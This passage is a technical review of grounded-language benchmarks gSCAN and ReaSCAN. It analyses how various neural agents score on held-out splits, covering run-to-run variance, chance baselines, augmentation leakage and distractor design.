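To pass the yellow-square split, an agent has to combine "yellow", learned from yellow circles and cylinders, with "square", learned from squares of every colour except red. Red squares should be harder because they were never targets in training, while yellow squares were. The baseline averaged 55% on yellow squares and 24% on red squares, which fits that ordering, but the standard deviations are so large that the means are weak evidence. For example, runs of about 16%, 55% and 94% would produce the yellow-square result.

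A repeat of the experiment shows that the means are unreliable. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) trained the same network with the same settings five more times. It averaged 30.05% ± 26.76 on yellow squares and 29.79% ± 17.70 on red squares, so the apparent advantage of yellow squares disappeared. On the random split it averaged 97.15%, almost the same as before.

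These runs differ only in random factors such as their starting weights. In every run the network learns the training instructions, but the training data don't determine how it responds when an instruction refers to a yellow square by its colour. A single run on a held-out split could therefore make the same design look like a success or a failure.

Ruis and colleagues also broke down the red-square scores by the wording of the instruction. They compared each figure with chance, meaning the score of an agent that picks an object at random and then performs the instruction correctly. Chance depends on how many objects the generator places. For "the square", it adds one object of another shape, so chance is one in two. For "the red square", it draws five distractors from the 11 other pairs of colour and shape, so chance is one in six. If the instruction has a size word, there are 12 objects.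 The last column of the table gives results for GECA, a method that alters the training data.

| Instruction refers to | Objects | Chance (%) | Baseline (%) | GECA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | 2 | 50 | 52.92 ± 36.81 | 95.09 ± 7.42 |
| "red square" | 6 | 16.67 | 8.48 ± 0.90 | 97.95 ± 0.14 |
| "small square" | 12 | 8.33 | 27.13 ± 41.38 | 66.26 ± 13.60 |
| "big square" | 12 | 8.33 | 22.96 ± 32.20 | 68.09 ± 20.90 |
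| "small red square" | 12 | 8.33 | 13.09 ± 14.07 | 78.64 ± 1.10 |
| "big red square" | 12 | 8.33 | 11.03 ± 10.29 | 77.88 ± 0.95 |

The most informative result is in the second row, where the baseline did worse than chance on "the red square". The small spread suggests that it did so in every run. An agent that understood only one of the two words would beat chance. Under the generator's rules, it would find the target about 48% of the time if it understood only "square", and about 61% if it understood only "red". So the baseline must have been avoiding red squares. It seems to have learned that they are never the target, as the FiLM network did in Spilsbury and Ilin's BabyAI test.

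The model could usually choose a more familiar object than the target, since nearly every such scene contains another square or another red object. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020) show an example in which the target was a small red square, but the baseline attended to two small blue squares and went to one of them. They describe this as a common mistake when the scene contains objects similar to targets from training.

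### Small circles: a guess behind the score

The small-circle split tests whether the agent understands that "small" is relative. In training, the small circle can be size 1, or size 3 if the other circle is size 4, but it is never size 2. In the test, "small" refers to a circle of size 2 beside a larger one.

The baseline scored 35.02%, which Ruis and colleagues found could be explained more simply by guessing than by partial understanding. They looked separately at the instructions that name a colour. On "the small red circle" and its counterparts in other colours, the baseline scored 53.00% ± 1.36. Whenever an instruction contains a size word, the generator places two sizes of each colour and shape it uses. An agent that understands "red circle" but not "small" is left with two candidates and will be right half the time if it picks one at random.

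The score without a colour should then be much lower, because the scene usually contains more than two circles. Ruis and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated. *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020) gives separate scores for each wording on the same test, and its totals imply that half of the test instructions name a colour. If so, the baseline scored about 17% on the other half, compared with roughly 24% for picking any circle at random.

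Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt tried to fix target identification directly by training the network to predict the target's location before producing any actions, then using that prediction to focus its attention on the grid. The two versions of their network scored 86–87% on yellow squares and 80–81% on red squares, but only 43–53% on small circles. The guessing pattern remained, with scores of 54–70% when the instruction named a colour and 29–42% when it didn't.

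Small circles are harder because an object is small only relative to other objects. Spilsbury and Ilin's target finder can combine "red" with "square", but it can't represent "small" because it scores each cell on its own. An agent can therefore represent colour and shape separately and still fail on small circles.

Gao and colleagues used a network that updates its description of each object using the other objects in the scene, and the instruction influences which ones count most. It averaged 87.32% on small circles, against 50.26% without this step. The standard deviation over six runs was 27.38, which would be consistent with five runs near 98% and one near 31%, close to the guessing baseline.

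### Heavy squares: why one split was easy

The agent has never pushed a square of size 3, so it should have to infer that the square is heavy and needs two pushes per cell. The baseline scored 92.52% on these squares, close to its 96.64% on the "push" instructions in the random split.

But training shows the agent in two ways that these squares need two pushes per cell. It has pulled the same squares 7,656 times, with two pulls per cell, and pushed size-3 circles and cylinders 32,738 times, with two pushes per cell. A network that ignores shape and learns "size 3 means push twice" will pass without learning anything about weight. The target is also familiar, because the agent has often had to go to a size-3 square.

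So an entangled agent can pass this split as easily as a factored one, because its habit for pushing a large circle also works for a large square. The small-circle split likewise withholds one pairing of familiar things, but an agent that has learned which sizes count as small has learned to exclude size 2, so its nearest habit gives the wrong answer.

Some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with weight. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the baseline found the right square but failed to predict a collision, and kept pushing after it had hit a green cylinder.

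### Does augmentation put the red squares back?

GECA, short for good-enough compositional data augmentation, raised the red-square score from 23.51% to 78.77% without changing the network's design. It finds phrases that occur in similar surroundings, treats them as interchangeable, and swaps them to make new examples. In gSCAN, it can change "walk to a red circle" to "walk to a red square", replacing the circle in the grid with a red square and leaving the actions unchanged.

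The original training set had no examples with a red square as the target, while the augmented set has 83,887, or 22% of the total. Test instructions that say only "the square", "the small square" or "the big square" are therefore no longer meaningfully new, because the agent has practised going to red squares when instructions described them in those words.

It is less clear whether GECA also put the phrase "red square" back into the training data. Ruis and colleagues report that none of the 83,887 examples includes the colour word. If that is right, GECA made the red-square split test the same thing as the yellow-square split, where the object is familiar as a target and only its full name is new. The network's 97.95% on "the red square" would then be a real success at combining two words.

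Other figures make that count look doubtful. The original data had 33,670 examples with a red circle as the target, and the instruction named the colour in 16,816 of them. GECA removed exactly 16,816 red-circle targets, and no instruction in the augmented set names a red circle. This would happen if GECA had replaced every "red circle" with something else, as in the paper's example, where it becomes "red square".

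The scores also look more like the result of practice than of generalisation. The standard deviation was only 0.14 on "the red square", but GECA scored 34.92% ± 39.30 on yellow squares, which supposedly had the same kind of exposure. Yellow squares were the target in only 10,936 augmented examples, which might account for some of the difference.

Even if the phrase did come back, GECA made its examples from the training data alone, so the result is fair evidence that GECA and the network together can handle red squares. It is poor evidence about the network on its own, because GECA's swapping rule did at least part of the recombining and the network then trained on the results. This counts as leakage when the question is whether an agent is factored or entangled. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt make the related objection that GECA uses more supervision than their method, because it regenerates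 the grid to match each new instruction.

The swapping also lowered GECA's score on the random split to 87.6%, about 10 points below the baseline. Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop to swaps between phrases that aren't interchangeable, since replacing a verb or an adverb changes which actions are correct.

Adding training data that leaves the same gaps can lower scores on the held-out splits. Ruis and Lake added examples with 150 invented adverbs to help with the adverb splits, but the training instructions still never referred to a yellow square by its color, and a red square was never the target. The baseline design's score on red squares fell from 29.79% to 10.27%, and its scores on yellow squares, small circles and heavy squares fell less. They suggest that more data with the same gaps made the network more confident in the wrong rule. They also enlarged the network when they added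 the data, so the data may not be the only cause.

Anyone who augments a training set can check for this kind of leakage by counting how often each held-out combination occurs in the augmented data as an object, as a target and as a phrase. Ruis and colleagues published such counts, which is why it's possible to question their result.

### The transformer of 2021

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, solved four of the splits without altering the data. They used a fairly small transformer, with about three million parameters, based on a design for combining images and text. Its cross-modal attention lets each word draw on the grid and each grid cell draw on the words, whereas earlier gSCAN networks had attention only from the words to the grid. The table gives mean exact match in per cent.

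| Network | Yellow squares | Red squares | Small circles | Heavy squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | 55.0 | 23.5 | 35.0 | 92.5 |
| Baseline with GECA | 34.9 | 78.8 | 33.2 | 86.0 |
| FiLM | 94.0 | 60.1 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | 99.1 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 99.3 |
| Transformer without cross-modal attention | 31.4 | 32.4 | 43.2 | 96.5 |
| Transformer with cross-modal attention | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

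The full transformer's results also varied little between runs, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less. Without cross-modal attention, the same design scored roughly the same as the baseline on everything except heavy squares. Both versions had the same training examples, so the examples can't explain the weaker version's lower scores.

The red-square split is still unfair in the strict sense of Geiger and colleagues, because the training data are also consistent with the rule "never go to a red square". The transformer's design seems to make the intended rule easier to learn.

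The amount of exposure matters too. Seven of the eight methods that Qiu and colleagues compared did better on yellow squares than on red squares. The exception was GECA, which had made red squares into targets. A later method by Hein and Diepold scored 73.5% on yellow squares and 99.4% on red, but it had extra supervision about which object was the goal.

An agent that ignored either "red" or "square" throughout would not score 99% on red squares, although ReaSCAN, a successor to gSCAN, found that many test items don't require both words. The transformer needed a lot of data to reach that score, and it still failed the new-direction and adverb splits, usually because it produced the wrong movements. Its success on red squares is good evidence that it can identify a target from a new combination of familiar words, at least in short instructions like these.

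The transformer had combined "red" with "square" almost perfectly when descriptions were short, but it did so much less reliably when they were longer. Qiu and colleagues generated about 260,000 new examples with instructions such as "walk to a blue square next to a red circle". They added distractors that match the target but stand in the wrong relation to other objects. The transformer scored 94.66% on a random split of this task. It scored 64.41% when the description involved a red square, which was withheld from training both as a target and as a landmark, and 49.58% when the description named a yellow square as the target.

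Later transformers closed that gap as well. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) lists results for GroCoT, a 2022 model by Sikarwar and colleagues. GroCoT scored 98.6% and 99.7% on those two relational splits, and at least 99.8% on the original yellow-square, red-square, small-circle and heavy-square splits.

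In an October 2024 version of their paper, Spilsbury and colleagues also retrained a slightly modified form of the 2021 transformer ten times. It averaged 94% ± 11 on yellow squares, 89% ± 13 on red squares and 93% ± 12 on small circles, compared with 100% and no visible spread on the random split. They used the random-split score to choose the point in training at which to test each run, as a designer without access to the held-out goals would have to do. That score did not show which runs would do worse on red squares.

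## Finding the target versus reaching it

A network can identify its target almost perfectly and still fail to reach it. The 2021 transformer scored 99% on gSCAN's red squares but 0% when the target lay south-west of the agent. In 2020 Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt called generalisation in navigation an open challenge, and for most later methods it has remained harder than identifying the target.

### A target to the south-west

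In gSCAN's new-direction split, the agent trains on targets in seven directions and is tested on the eighth. Qiu and colleagues show a test case with the instruction "walk to a blue square". The agent faces east, and the square is one cell west and one cell south of it. The correct answer is to turn left twice, walk, turn left and walk. The transformer's answer was to turn right and walk, so the agent stopped one cell east of the square, in the same row.

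The agent always starts facing east, and the demonstrations travel horizontally before vertically. These two rules determine the plain walking route to a target one step away in each direction.

| Target lies | Actions | In training |
|---|---|---|
| East | walk | yes |
| North | left, walk | yes |
| South | right, walk | yes |
| West | left, left, walk | yes |
| North-east | walk, left, walk | yes |
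| South-east | walk, right, walk | yes |
| North-west | left, left, walk, right, walk | yes |
| South-west | left, left, walk, left, walk | no |

The transformer's mistake is consistent with the routes it saw in training. Every plain route in training ends after its vertical part, so a network that starts by going south has never had to continue afterwards. A route that starts by going west either ends there or turns right, never left. Ruis and colleagues saw the same mistake in their 2020 baseline, which usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn towards the target.

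The baseline scored 0% in all three runs, even though its attention was on the correct cell and it ended in the target's row or column 63% of the time. The transformer ended in the correct row in 45% of cases and the correct column in 33%, but never in both.

A factored agent should pass this split. In the notation Plan(P̂, s, G(g)), G picks out the blue square's cell, P̂ models the effects of turning and walking, and Plan searches for steps that lead to the cell. The search works the same way for a cell to the south-west as for any other. This is an inference from the definition of a factored agent, and it assumes that the agent could learn P̂ from the training data. That assumption is uncertain because an agent facing west never turns left in the plain routes above. That move appears essentially only in the spins of "while spinning" instructions, which take the agent through all four headings.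 The agent has to work out that a left turn has the same effect from every heading.

### Unfamiliar sequences of turns

Ruis and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation for the 0%. A south-west route needs three left turns, or two right turns, spread over the sequence. The decoder, the part of the network that outputs the actions, may be unable to produce a pattern it never produced in training. If so, the agent might still have separable knowledge of its goal and its world, and fail only when it outputs the actions.

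In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) tested this by giving the agent a random heading at the start of each example. The actions that lead south-west from one heading lead north-east from the opposite one. For example, "walk, left, walk" takes an agent facing west to the south-west and an agent facing east to the north-east. The new training data therefore included all the turn patterns needed for plain south-west routes. It also included the missing left turn from west, since an agent starting out facing west sometimes had a target due south.

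The baseline still scored only 0.28%. Exact match counts a correct route as wrong if it differs from the expected one, but this rarely happened. On plain walking instructions, two of the three trained networks found no such routes, and the third found them in 0.01% of cases.

Unfamiliar turns can't be the whole explanation, because the network had practised the right sequences, as well as going south and going west. It used none of this for south-west targets, which is what one would expect if it had learned a separate habit for each combination of heading and direction.

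### The right object, the wrong manner

gSCAN's two adverb splits also test movement. An agent that walks "cautiously" turns left, right, right and left before each step. An agent that moves "while spinning" makes four left turns each time. Training includes only one example of "cautiously", and it never pairs "pull" with "while spinning".

In these tests, the 2021 transformer was much better at finding the target object than at producing the right actions. Its final position matched the target's in 98% of the "cautiously" cases and 88% of the "pull while spinning" cases, but its exact-match scores were 0% and 22%. Final position is a rough measure, because an agent that pushes or pulls an object may end up outside the object's original cell.

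"Pull while spinning" is a new combination of familiar components, so a factored agent should manage it. "Cautiously" is closer to a new component. A single demonstration may fit several rules about when to look around, so failure on that split is weak evidence of entanglement. But more demonstrations helped the baseline surprisingly little. It scored 0.47% with five demonstrations, 2.04% with ten and 4.63% with fifty.

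Very different networks get almost the same score on "pull while spinning". The 2020 baseline scored 22.70%, the 2021 transformer 22.16% with a standard deviation of 0.01, and Setzler and colleagues' method 21.94%. They are probably all solving the same easy cases. Ruis and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the required sequence got longer, so the easy cases may be those with the shortest sequences.

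### Telling the agent where the target is

Attention on the right cell is weak evidence that an agent has located the target. On red squares, the baseline attended most to the correct object in 47% of the episodes it got wrong. A more direct test is to give the agent the target's location and see whether its score improves.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) did this with their transformer, GroCoT, in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*. They numbered the 36 cells of the grid and added the target's number to the end of each instruction during both training and testing. On ReaSCAN, which has longer descriptions than gSCAN, GroCoT scored 99.9% on all seven held-out splits. Without the number, it scored as low as 27.3% on one of them. Sikarwar and colleagues concluded that the models are highly competent at navigation and that the main difficulty is identifying the target.

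That conclusion is too broad. The seven splits hold out combinations of colour, shape and size words, pairs of objects or relations, and sentence structures. None holds out a direction or a manner of moving, so the 99.9% was measured only on familiar kinds of navigation.

Sikarwar and colleagues ran the same test on gSCAN, where adding the cell number made almost no difference to the movement splits. GroCoT scored 0.0% on both south-west targets and "cautiously", with or without the number. On "pull while spinning", adding it raised the score from 22.9% to 23.4%. GroCoT already scored at least 99.8% on the other four splits without the cell number, so adding it could gain at most 0.2 percentage points there. The remaining errors were in movement, although Sikarwar and colleagues interpret the gSCAN results as showing that target identification is the main challenge in most splits.

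Hein and Diepold (2022), in *A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN*, got a similar result with a much smaller network. Its attention step selects one cell and passes that cell's contents and location to a controller. Giving the controller the correct cell raised the score on yellow squares from 73.5% to 100%, but the score on south-west targets went from 2.2% to 1.9%.

Hein and Diepold also tested a version in which the controller did not have to turn two absolute positions into a direction, because it received the distances to the selected cell in rows and columns. That version selected the right cell in 91% of the south-west cases but completed only 0.8% of them correctly.

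### How one attention layer finds a red cylinder

A network can also pass a colour-shape split without being able to move. Sikarwar and colleagues built a small task, RefEx, that keeps only the target-identification part of ReaSCAN. In its simplest version, the network receives a colour word, a shape word and a 36-cell grid, and must pick the cell containing the described object. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one attention head on this task and worked out how it computes its answer.

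The network gives each cell i a score and picks the highest. The score is approximately

Lᵢ ≈ 2 + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where j runs over the two words of the instruction. The attention weight αᵢⱼ is how much cell i draws on word j, and it is large when the word matches the cell's colour or shape. The number sⱼ is the learned contribution of that word. The 2 is a constant, so it doesn't affect which cell wins.

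For the instruction "red cylinder", a cell with a red cylinder matches both words and gets two large contributions. A cell with a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a cell with a green square gets none.

Some invented numbers show how this works even though each cell's attention weights must add up to 1. Each cell divides its attention among the two words and the 36 cells, 38 items in all. Suppose a matching word has a weight of 20 before normalization, everything else has a weight of 1, and sⱼ is 10 for both words. The other cells contribute almost nothing to the score.

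| Object in the cell | Share of attention on the two words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 40/76 = 0.53 | 7.3 |
| Blue cylinder or red circle | 21/57 = 0.37 | 5.7 |
| Green square | 2/38 = 0.05 | 2.5 |

If the network has learned to match "red" with red things and "cylinder" with cylinders, this calculation gives a red cylinder the highest score, even if the network has never been given that goal before. Spilsbury and Ilin's BabyAI target finder works similarly, but it multiplies the matches instead of adding them.

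During training, green squares are never targets in one RefEx split, and red circles never appear in another. The network at first did perfectly on red circles but much worse on green squares, which it had often seen in the background. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that it had learned to treat green squares as distractors. When they cut the number of green squares in the background by about 75%, the score on green squares rose to 100%, so in this case less exposure to the held-out object made the test easier.

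The same single layer also handled size words. Larger objects match "big" more strongly, so choosing the highest score also compares the objects' sizes. The network needed a second layer when the instruction described an object by its relation to another, such as having the same colour.

RefEx involves no actions, so the network has no planner and no knowledge of what actions do. Success on a new colour-shape combination is therefore evidence about G, the part that turns words into a target, but not about P̂ or Plan. The same is true of transformers' 99% score on gSCAN's red squares, because those agents have to move, but only along routes like the ones they practised.

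### Methods that did better, and what their designers supplied

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) describes the most clearly factored agent tested on gSCAN. GPT-3, a pretrained language model, turns the instruction into logical facts, and a logic program works out the actions. The agent's score of 100% supports the inference that an agent with a separable planner should pass. It doesn't show that an agent can learn such a planner from gSCAN's demonstrations, because the designers wrote the program's rules for how the world works and what the adverbs mean.

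*Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) was the first paper to report any success by a learned agent on south-west targets. Its network arranges its modules differently for each instruction. The table compares its exact match, in per cent, with that of later methods.

| Method | South-west | "Cautiously" | "Pull while spinning" | What the designers supplied |
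|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compositional Networks* | 11.5 | 1.1 | 21.0 | Modules arranged to fit the instruction |
| Ruis and Lake | 0.0 | 80.0 (five examples) | 76.8 | Separate training for each module; 150 extra adverbs |
| Setzler and colleagues | 43.6 | 0.0 | 22.0 | Grid updated after every action; random starting headings |
| Hein and Diepold | 2.2 | 0.0 | 98.4 | Feedback on the correct target; current position and heading |
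| Spilsbury and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 80 | Worked examples generated for each test case |
| *Coupling Large Language Models* | 100 | 100 | 100 | Pretrained language model; hand-written rules |

Ruis and Lake's 0% on south-west targets is especially informative because their agent's modular design might be expected to help. One module finds the agent and the target and passes their positions to a second, which generates the route. Other modules add the pushing or pulling and adjust the sequence for the adverb. But the route module is a network trained only on routes in the other seven directions. Separating navigation from target identification doesn't give the agent a planner that can work out routes in a new direction.

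Their adverb scores depended heavily on the extra data, which they generated with a hand-built language of rules for changing action sequences. Without the 150 invented adverbs, the modular agent scored 11% on "cautiously" and 26% on "pull while spinning". Nearly all of the improvement on "cautiously" came from adding a single similar adverb, which meant looking right and then left before each step. Ruis and Lake suggest that the networks may be reasoning by nearest neighbour, which would be closer to reusing behaviour learned for a similar adverb than to learning what adverbs do in general.

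Among the learned agents, Hein and Diepold's small network did best on "pull while spinning", and it scored 98.9% when they held out three verb-adverb pairings at once. The network stores its last 20 actions and headings and learns to rely mostly on the recent ones, which is enough to count the turns in a spin, whichever verb comes next. Without the learned attention to past actions, its score fell from 98.4% to 23.8%.

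They also found that some weaker versions of the network did well on this split after one batch of training data and badly after another, while their performance on familiar instructions did not change correspondingly. A score from a single point in training can therefore be misleading. They suggest this as a reason for the large spread in Gao and colleagues' results, which averaged 33.6% with a standard deviation of 20.8.

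Spilsbury and colleagues used in-context learning, in which a network receives worked examples along with the problem. For each test case, one network writes up to 16 related instructions for the same grid, another solves them, and a third uses these solutions to answer the original instruction. The researchers shuffled the names of the actions during training, so the third network had to copy patterns from the examples. "Four left turns, then pull" has the same pattern as "four walks, then push", which is common in training. They attribute the 80% on "pull while spinning" partly to this.

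They attribute the 3% score on south-west targets to the rarity of the pattern, which only 6% of the training data matches even after shuffling. But 6% is about 22,000 training examples, so rarity seems an incomplete explanation. When they replaced the generated examples with ideal ones, which showed the route from the same starting point to the same object, the score rose only to 50%.

Setzler and colleagues' recursive decoding did best on south-west targets among the learned agents. Their network chooses one action, a program updates the grid, and the network treats the updated grid as a new problem. Once the agent has gone far enough west, the target is due south, a direction covered in training. They tested this with and without random starting headings. The figures are exact-match percentages on south-west targets.

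| | Always starts facing east | Random starting heading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence from the first grid | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| One action at a time, grid updated | 3.11 | 43.60 |

Neither change did much alone, likely because the left turn from west appears in the original training data only inside spins. An agent that has walked west until it is level with the target still has to make that turn, and updating the grid doesn't teach it how. Hein and Diepold's agent also receives its current position and heading at every step, and its 2.2% with the original data fits this explanation.

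Recursive decoding worked more often than the 43.60% indicates. On plain walking instructions, the agent reached the target 86% of the time, and more than a third of those routes differed from the expected one. Sometimes it set off the wrong way and then corrected itself. These alternative routes were on average within 5 actions of the expected length, while random walks were about 250 actions longer, so the agent wasn't just wandering until it hit the target.

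The updated grid partly replaces the P̂ of a factored agent, because the network can see where its actions have taken it instead of having to predict this. Setzler and colleagues count this as a limitation, but note that agents in more natural settings get such feedback anyway. An agent that fails gSCAN's south-west test when it must plan the whole route in advance might therefore manage the same journey in BabyAI, where it gets a new view after every step.

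## ReaSCAN: making every word of the instruction necessary

A high score on gSCAN's yellow or red squares doesn't show that an agent combined two words if it could find the target with just one, as it could in many test items. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) audited gSCAN and then built ReaSCAN, a successor with longer instructions and with distractors chosen to expose an agent that skips part of the instruction.

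### Words an agent could skip in gSCAN

The instructions in the yellow-square test name both a colour and a shape, but if the scene has only one yellow object, "yellow" is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues counted how often this happens.

| What the agent needs to find the yellow square | Share of test items (%) |
|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 62.7 |
| Colour (shape alone isn't enough) | 25.2 |
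| Shape (colour alone isn't enough) | 10.6 |
| Either one | 1.4 |

On the red-square split, the agent needs both words in 62.5% of items.

gSCAN's random choice of distractors would produce about these figures. The generator draws five of the 11 other pairs of colour and shape. Two of the 11 are yellow, so it draws no other yellow object with probability C(9,5)/C(11,5) = 126/462, or 27%. Three are squares, so it draws no other square with probability 56/462, or 12%. The audit's totals are 26.6% for colour and 12.0% for shape.

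An agent that reads only the colour can therefore score quite well. It finds the target in the 26.6% of items where colour is enough. If it has exactly two yellow candidates in every other item and picks one at random, its expected score is

0.266 + 0.734 / 2 ≈ 0.63.

This assumes the agent handles size words and movement perfectly. The true figure is slightly lower, about 61%, because some scenes contain three yellow shapes.

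So a score of around 60% on these splits is no evidence that an agent combined two words. For example, FiLM scored 60% on red squares, but an agent that read only "red" would get the same score. The audit gives much less reason to doubt the 2021 transformer's scores of over 99%.

Word order doesn't matter in gSCAN either. Someone given the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" in a random order can still work out what to do, because the instruction mentions only one object. Sikarwar and colleagues in effect confirmed this with the one-layer network that finds red cylinders. In the simpler versions of their task, it found new combinations perfectly without any information about word order.

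Wu and colleagues also criticised the distractors. Their number depends on the wording of the instruction, so the chance of guessing right does too, and most of them have little in common with the target. For "the small red circle", an agent that understands "red circle" only has to compare two objects, and the rest of the scene could change without affecting the answer. (This isn't quite true of pushing and pulling, since other objects can block the way.)

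### Adding relative clauses

ReaSCAN keeps gSCAN's 6-by-6 grid, its verbs and its exact-match scoring. The main change to the instructions is that they can describe the target by its relation to other objects, as in "walk to the circle that is in the same row as a blue square". There are six relations: same row, same column, same colour, same shape, same size, and "inside of", which always refers to a box. Training commands have no relative clause, one, or two joined by "and".

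Wu and colleagues used all 675 commands without a clause, and sampled 2,025 with one clause and 3,375 with two. They aimed for 180 scenes per command. They left out commands with a much shorter equivalent, such as "the square that is in the same colour as the red circle", which means "the red square".

Word order now matters, because the agent has to know which colour belongs to which object and which object is the target. But a relative clause is no use as a test if only one object in the scene could be the target anyway, so ReaSCAN also needs carefully chosen distractors.

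### One command worked through

Suppose the command is "walk to a green square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a small red circle". The generator first places the three objects named in the command so that both relations hold. It then adds several kinds of distractors. The room below is an invented example that follows ReaSCAN's rules.

| Object | Row | Column | Purpose |
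|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 2 | 3 | Target |
| Blue cylinder | 2 | 6 | Landmark for the row |
| Small red circle | 5 | 3 | Landmark for the column |
| Green square | 2 | 1 | Fits the row clause only |
| Green square | 4 | 3 | Fits the column clause only |
| Green square | 2 | 4 | Fits if the agent ignores "small" |
| Big red circle | 6 | 4 | Makes the square in row 2, column 4 plausible |
| Green square | 6 | 5 | Fits if the agent swaps "blue" and "red" |
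| Red cylinder | 6 | 1 | Makes the square in row 6 plausible |
| Small blue circle | 3 | 5 | Makes the square in row 6 plausible |

The green squares at row 2, column 1 and at row 4, column 3 are relation-based distractors. An agent that understands only the row clause has three candidates, all in row 2, while one that understands only the column clause has two.

The green square at row 2, column 4 is an attribute-based distractor. To make one, the generator changes a single size, colour or shape in the command and adds objects that fit the altered version. Here it changed "small red circle" to "big red circle".

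The last green square, in row 6, is a word-swap distractor, which Wu and colleagues call isomorphism-based. It fits the description "in the same row as a red cylinder and in the same column as a small blue circle", which uses the instruction's words in a different order. An agent that ignores word order can't choose between this square and the target.

With so many near-matches, two objects might fit the command by accident. To check for this, the generator turns the room into a graph, with a node for each object and a link for each relation between two objects. It also turns the command into a small graph with three nodes (green square, blue cylinder, small red circle) and two links (same row, same column). A matching algorithm then finds every place where the small graph fits inside the large one. In this room, only the square at row 2, column 3 fits. If the room also had a blue cylinder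 in row 4, the square at row 4, column 3 would fit too, and the generator would discard the room and build another.

The graph check guarantees that there is only one right answer, but the agent may not need every word to find it. Every square in the example room is green, so the agent could ignore "green". Wu and colleagues estimate that making every attribute necessary in a two-clause command could take more than 600 distractors, and ReaSCAN's scenes hold at most 16 objects. They therefore make a random selection of phrases necessary in each scene, so the agent can't know in advance which words it can skip. Nearly all scenes with a relative clause have relation-based distractors, but only about 60% of two-clause scenes have attribute-based ones.

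### How much the distractors matter

To test the effect of the distractors, Wu and colleagues generated a second set of two-clause scenes in which all distractors were random. They trained and tested the same two networks on each set, the 2020 gSCAN baseline and the network by Gao and colleagues that describes each object in relation to the others. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Commands | 2020 baseline | Gao and colleagues |
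|---|---|---|
| No clause | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| One clause | 61.3 | 97.2 |
| Two clauses, designed distractors | 52.8 | 96.9 |
| Two clauses, random distractors | 89.8 | 98.0 |

With random distractors, the baseline seems to handle two-clause commands nearly as well as commands with no clause, but with designed distractors its score is 37 points lower. Gao and colleagues' network loses only about 1 point, so the gap between the two networks is large with designed distractors but small with random ones.

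With random distractors, an agent could do well even if it ignored both clauses. For a rough estimate, suppose the target is a green square and the room has ten distractors, each equally likely to be any of the 12 pairs of colour and shape. The chance that none of them is a green square is (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%. An agent that picked a green square at random would be right about 67% of the time. In the worked example, the same agent would be right 20% of the time.

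This experiment held no goals out. Wu and colleagues generated many scenes for each command and then split the data at random, so the networks had trained on almost every test command. The 52.8% score therefore reflects failures on familiar instructions in new scenes. Some of these failures were due to the training data, since the baseline scored 73.2% on two-clause commands when it trained on all three kinds of command together.

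### Scores on the held-out splits

ReaSCAN has five splits that hold out combinations of attributes, objects or relations:

- **A1** withholds the phrase "yellow square", with or without a size word. The training data include 52,820 examples with "yellow cylinder" and 90,693 with "blue square".
- **A2** withholds red squares as targets, and the phrase "red square" everywhere in the command. Red squares still appear in the background.
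- **A3** withholds "small cylinder", including versions with a colour.
- **B1** withholds pairs of objects, so that "small red circle" and "big blue square", for example, never occur in the same command.
- **B2** withholds commands that use both "same size as" and "inside of".

Two further splits hold out sentence structures, and one of these, C2, turned out to be unfair.

The table compares five networks. The last column is from *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2023), which modifies GroCoT so that each word attends only to words linked to it in a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The modified network also uses the same weights in every layer of its encoder, the part that reads the command and the grid.

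| Split | 2020 baseline | Gao and colleagues | 2021 transformer | GroCoT | Kamali and Kordjamshidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "yellow square" | 50.4 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| A2: red squares as targets | 14.7 | 42.1 | 58.9 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| A3: "small cylinder" | 51.0 | 87.5 | 93.3 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| B1: new pairs of objects | 52.2 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| B2: new pair of relations | 39.4 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 |

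Wu and colleagues conclude that gSCAN overestimated what networks can do. The red-square results are the strongest evidence for this. Gao and colleagues' network scored 80% on gSCAN's red squares and 42% on ReaSCAN's, while the 2021 transformer scored 99% and 59%. Long commands alone don't explain the drop, at least for Gao and colleagues' network, which scored 99.0% on familiar ReaSCAN commands. The drop was much smaller on yellow squares, from 99.1% to 92.3% for Gao and colleagues' network and from 99.9% to 96.7% for the transformer. Both networks could evidently combine "yellow" with "square" even when they needed both words.

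GroCoT's 99.6% on A1 is stronger evidence that a network can identify a target from a new combination of words than any gSCAN score is, because the scenes contain other yellow objects and other squares, and the commands can include two relative clauses.

One reason for caution is that the researchers used examples from the held-out splits to choose which version of each network to test. Sikarwar and colleagues picked the best point in training using a validation set with examples from every held-out split, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi did the same with 500 examples from each split. The networks never trained on these examples, but this is still a mild form of leakage, because a designer without access to the new goals might have picked a worse version.

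### Why red squares got harder

A2 is the hardest of the three attribute splits for every network in the table. ReaSCAN's improved distractors may be part of the reason. If the command mentions a red circle or a blue square, a red square is a natural attribute-based distractor. Red squares appear in the background of 266,164 training examples, about half of the set, and going to one is always wrong. The distractors that force the agent to read both words therefore also give it a lot of evidence for the rule "never go to a red square".

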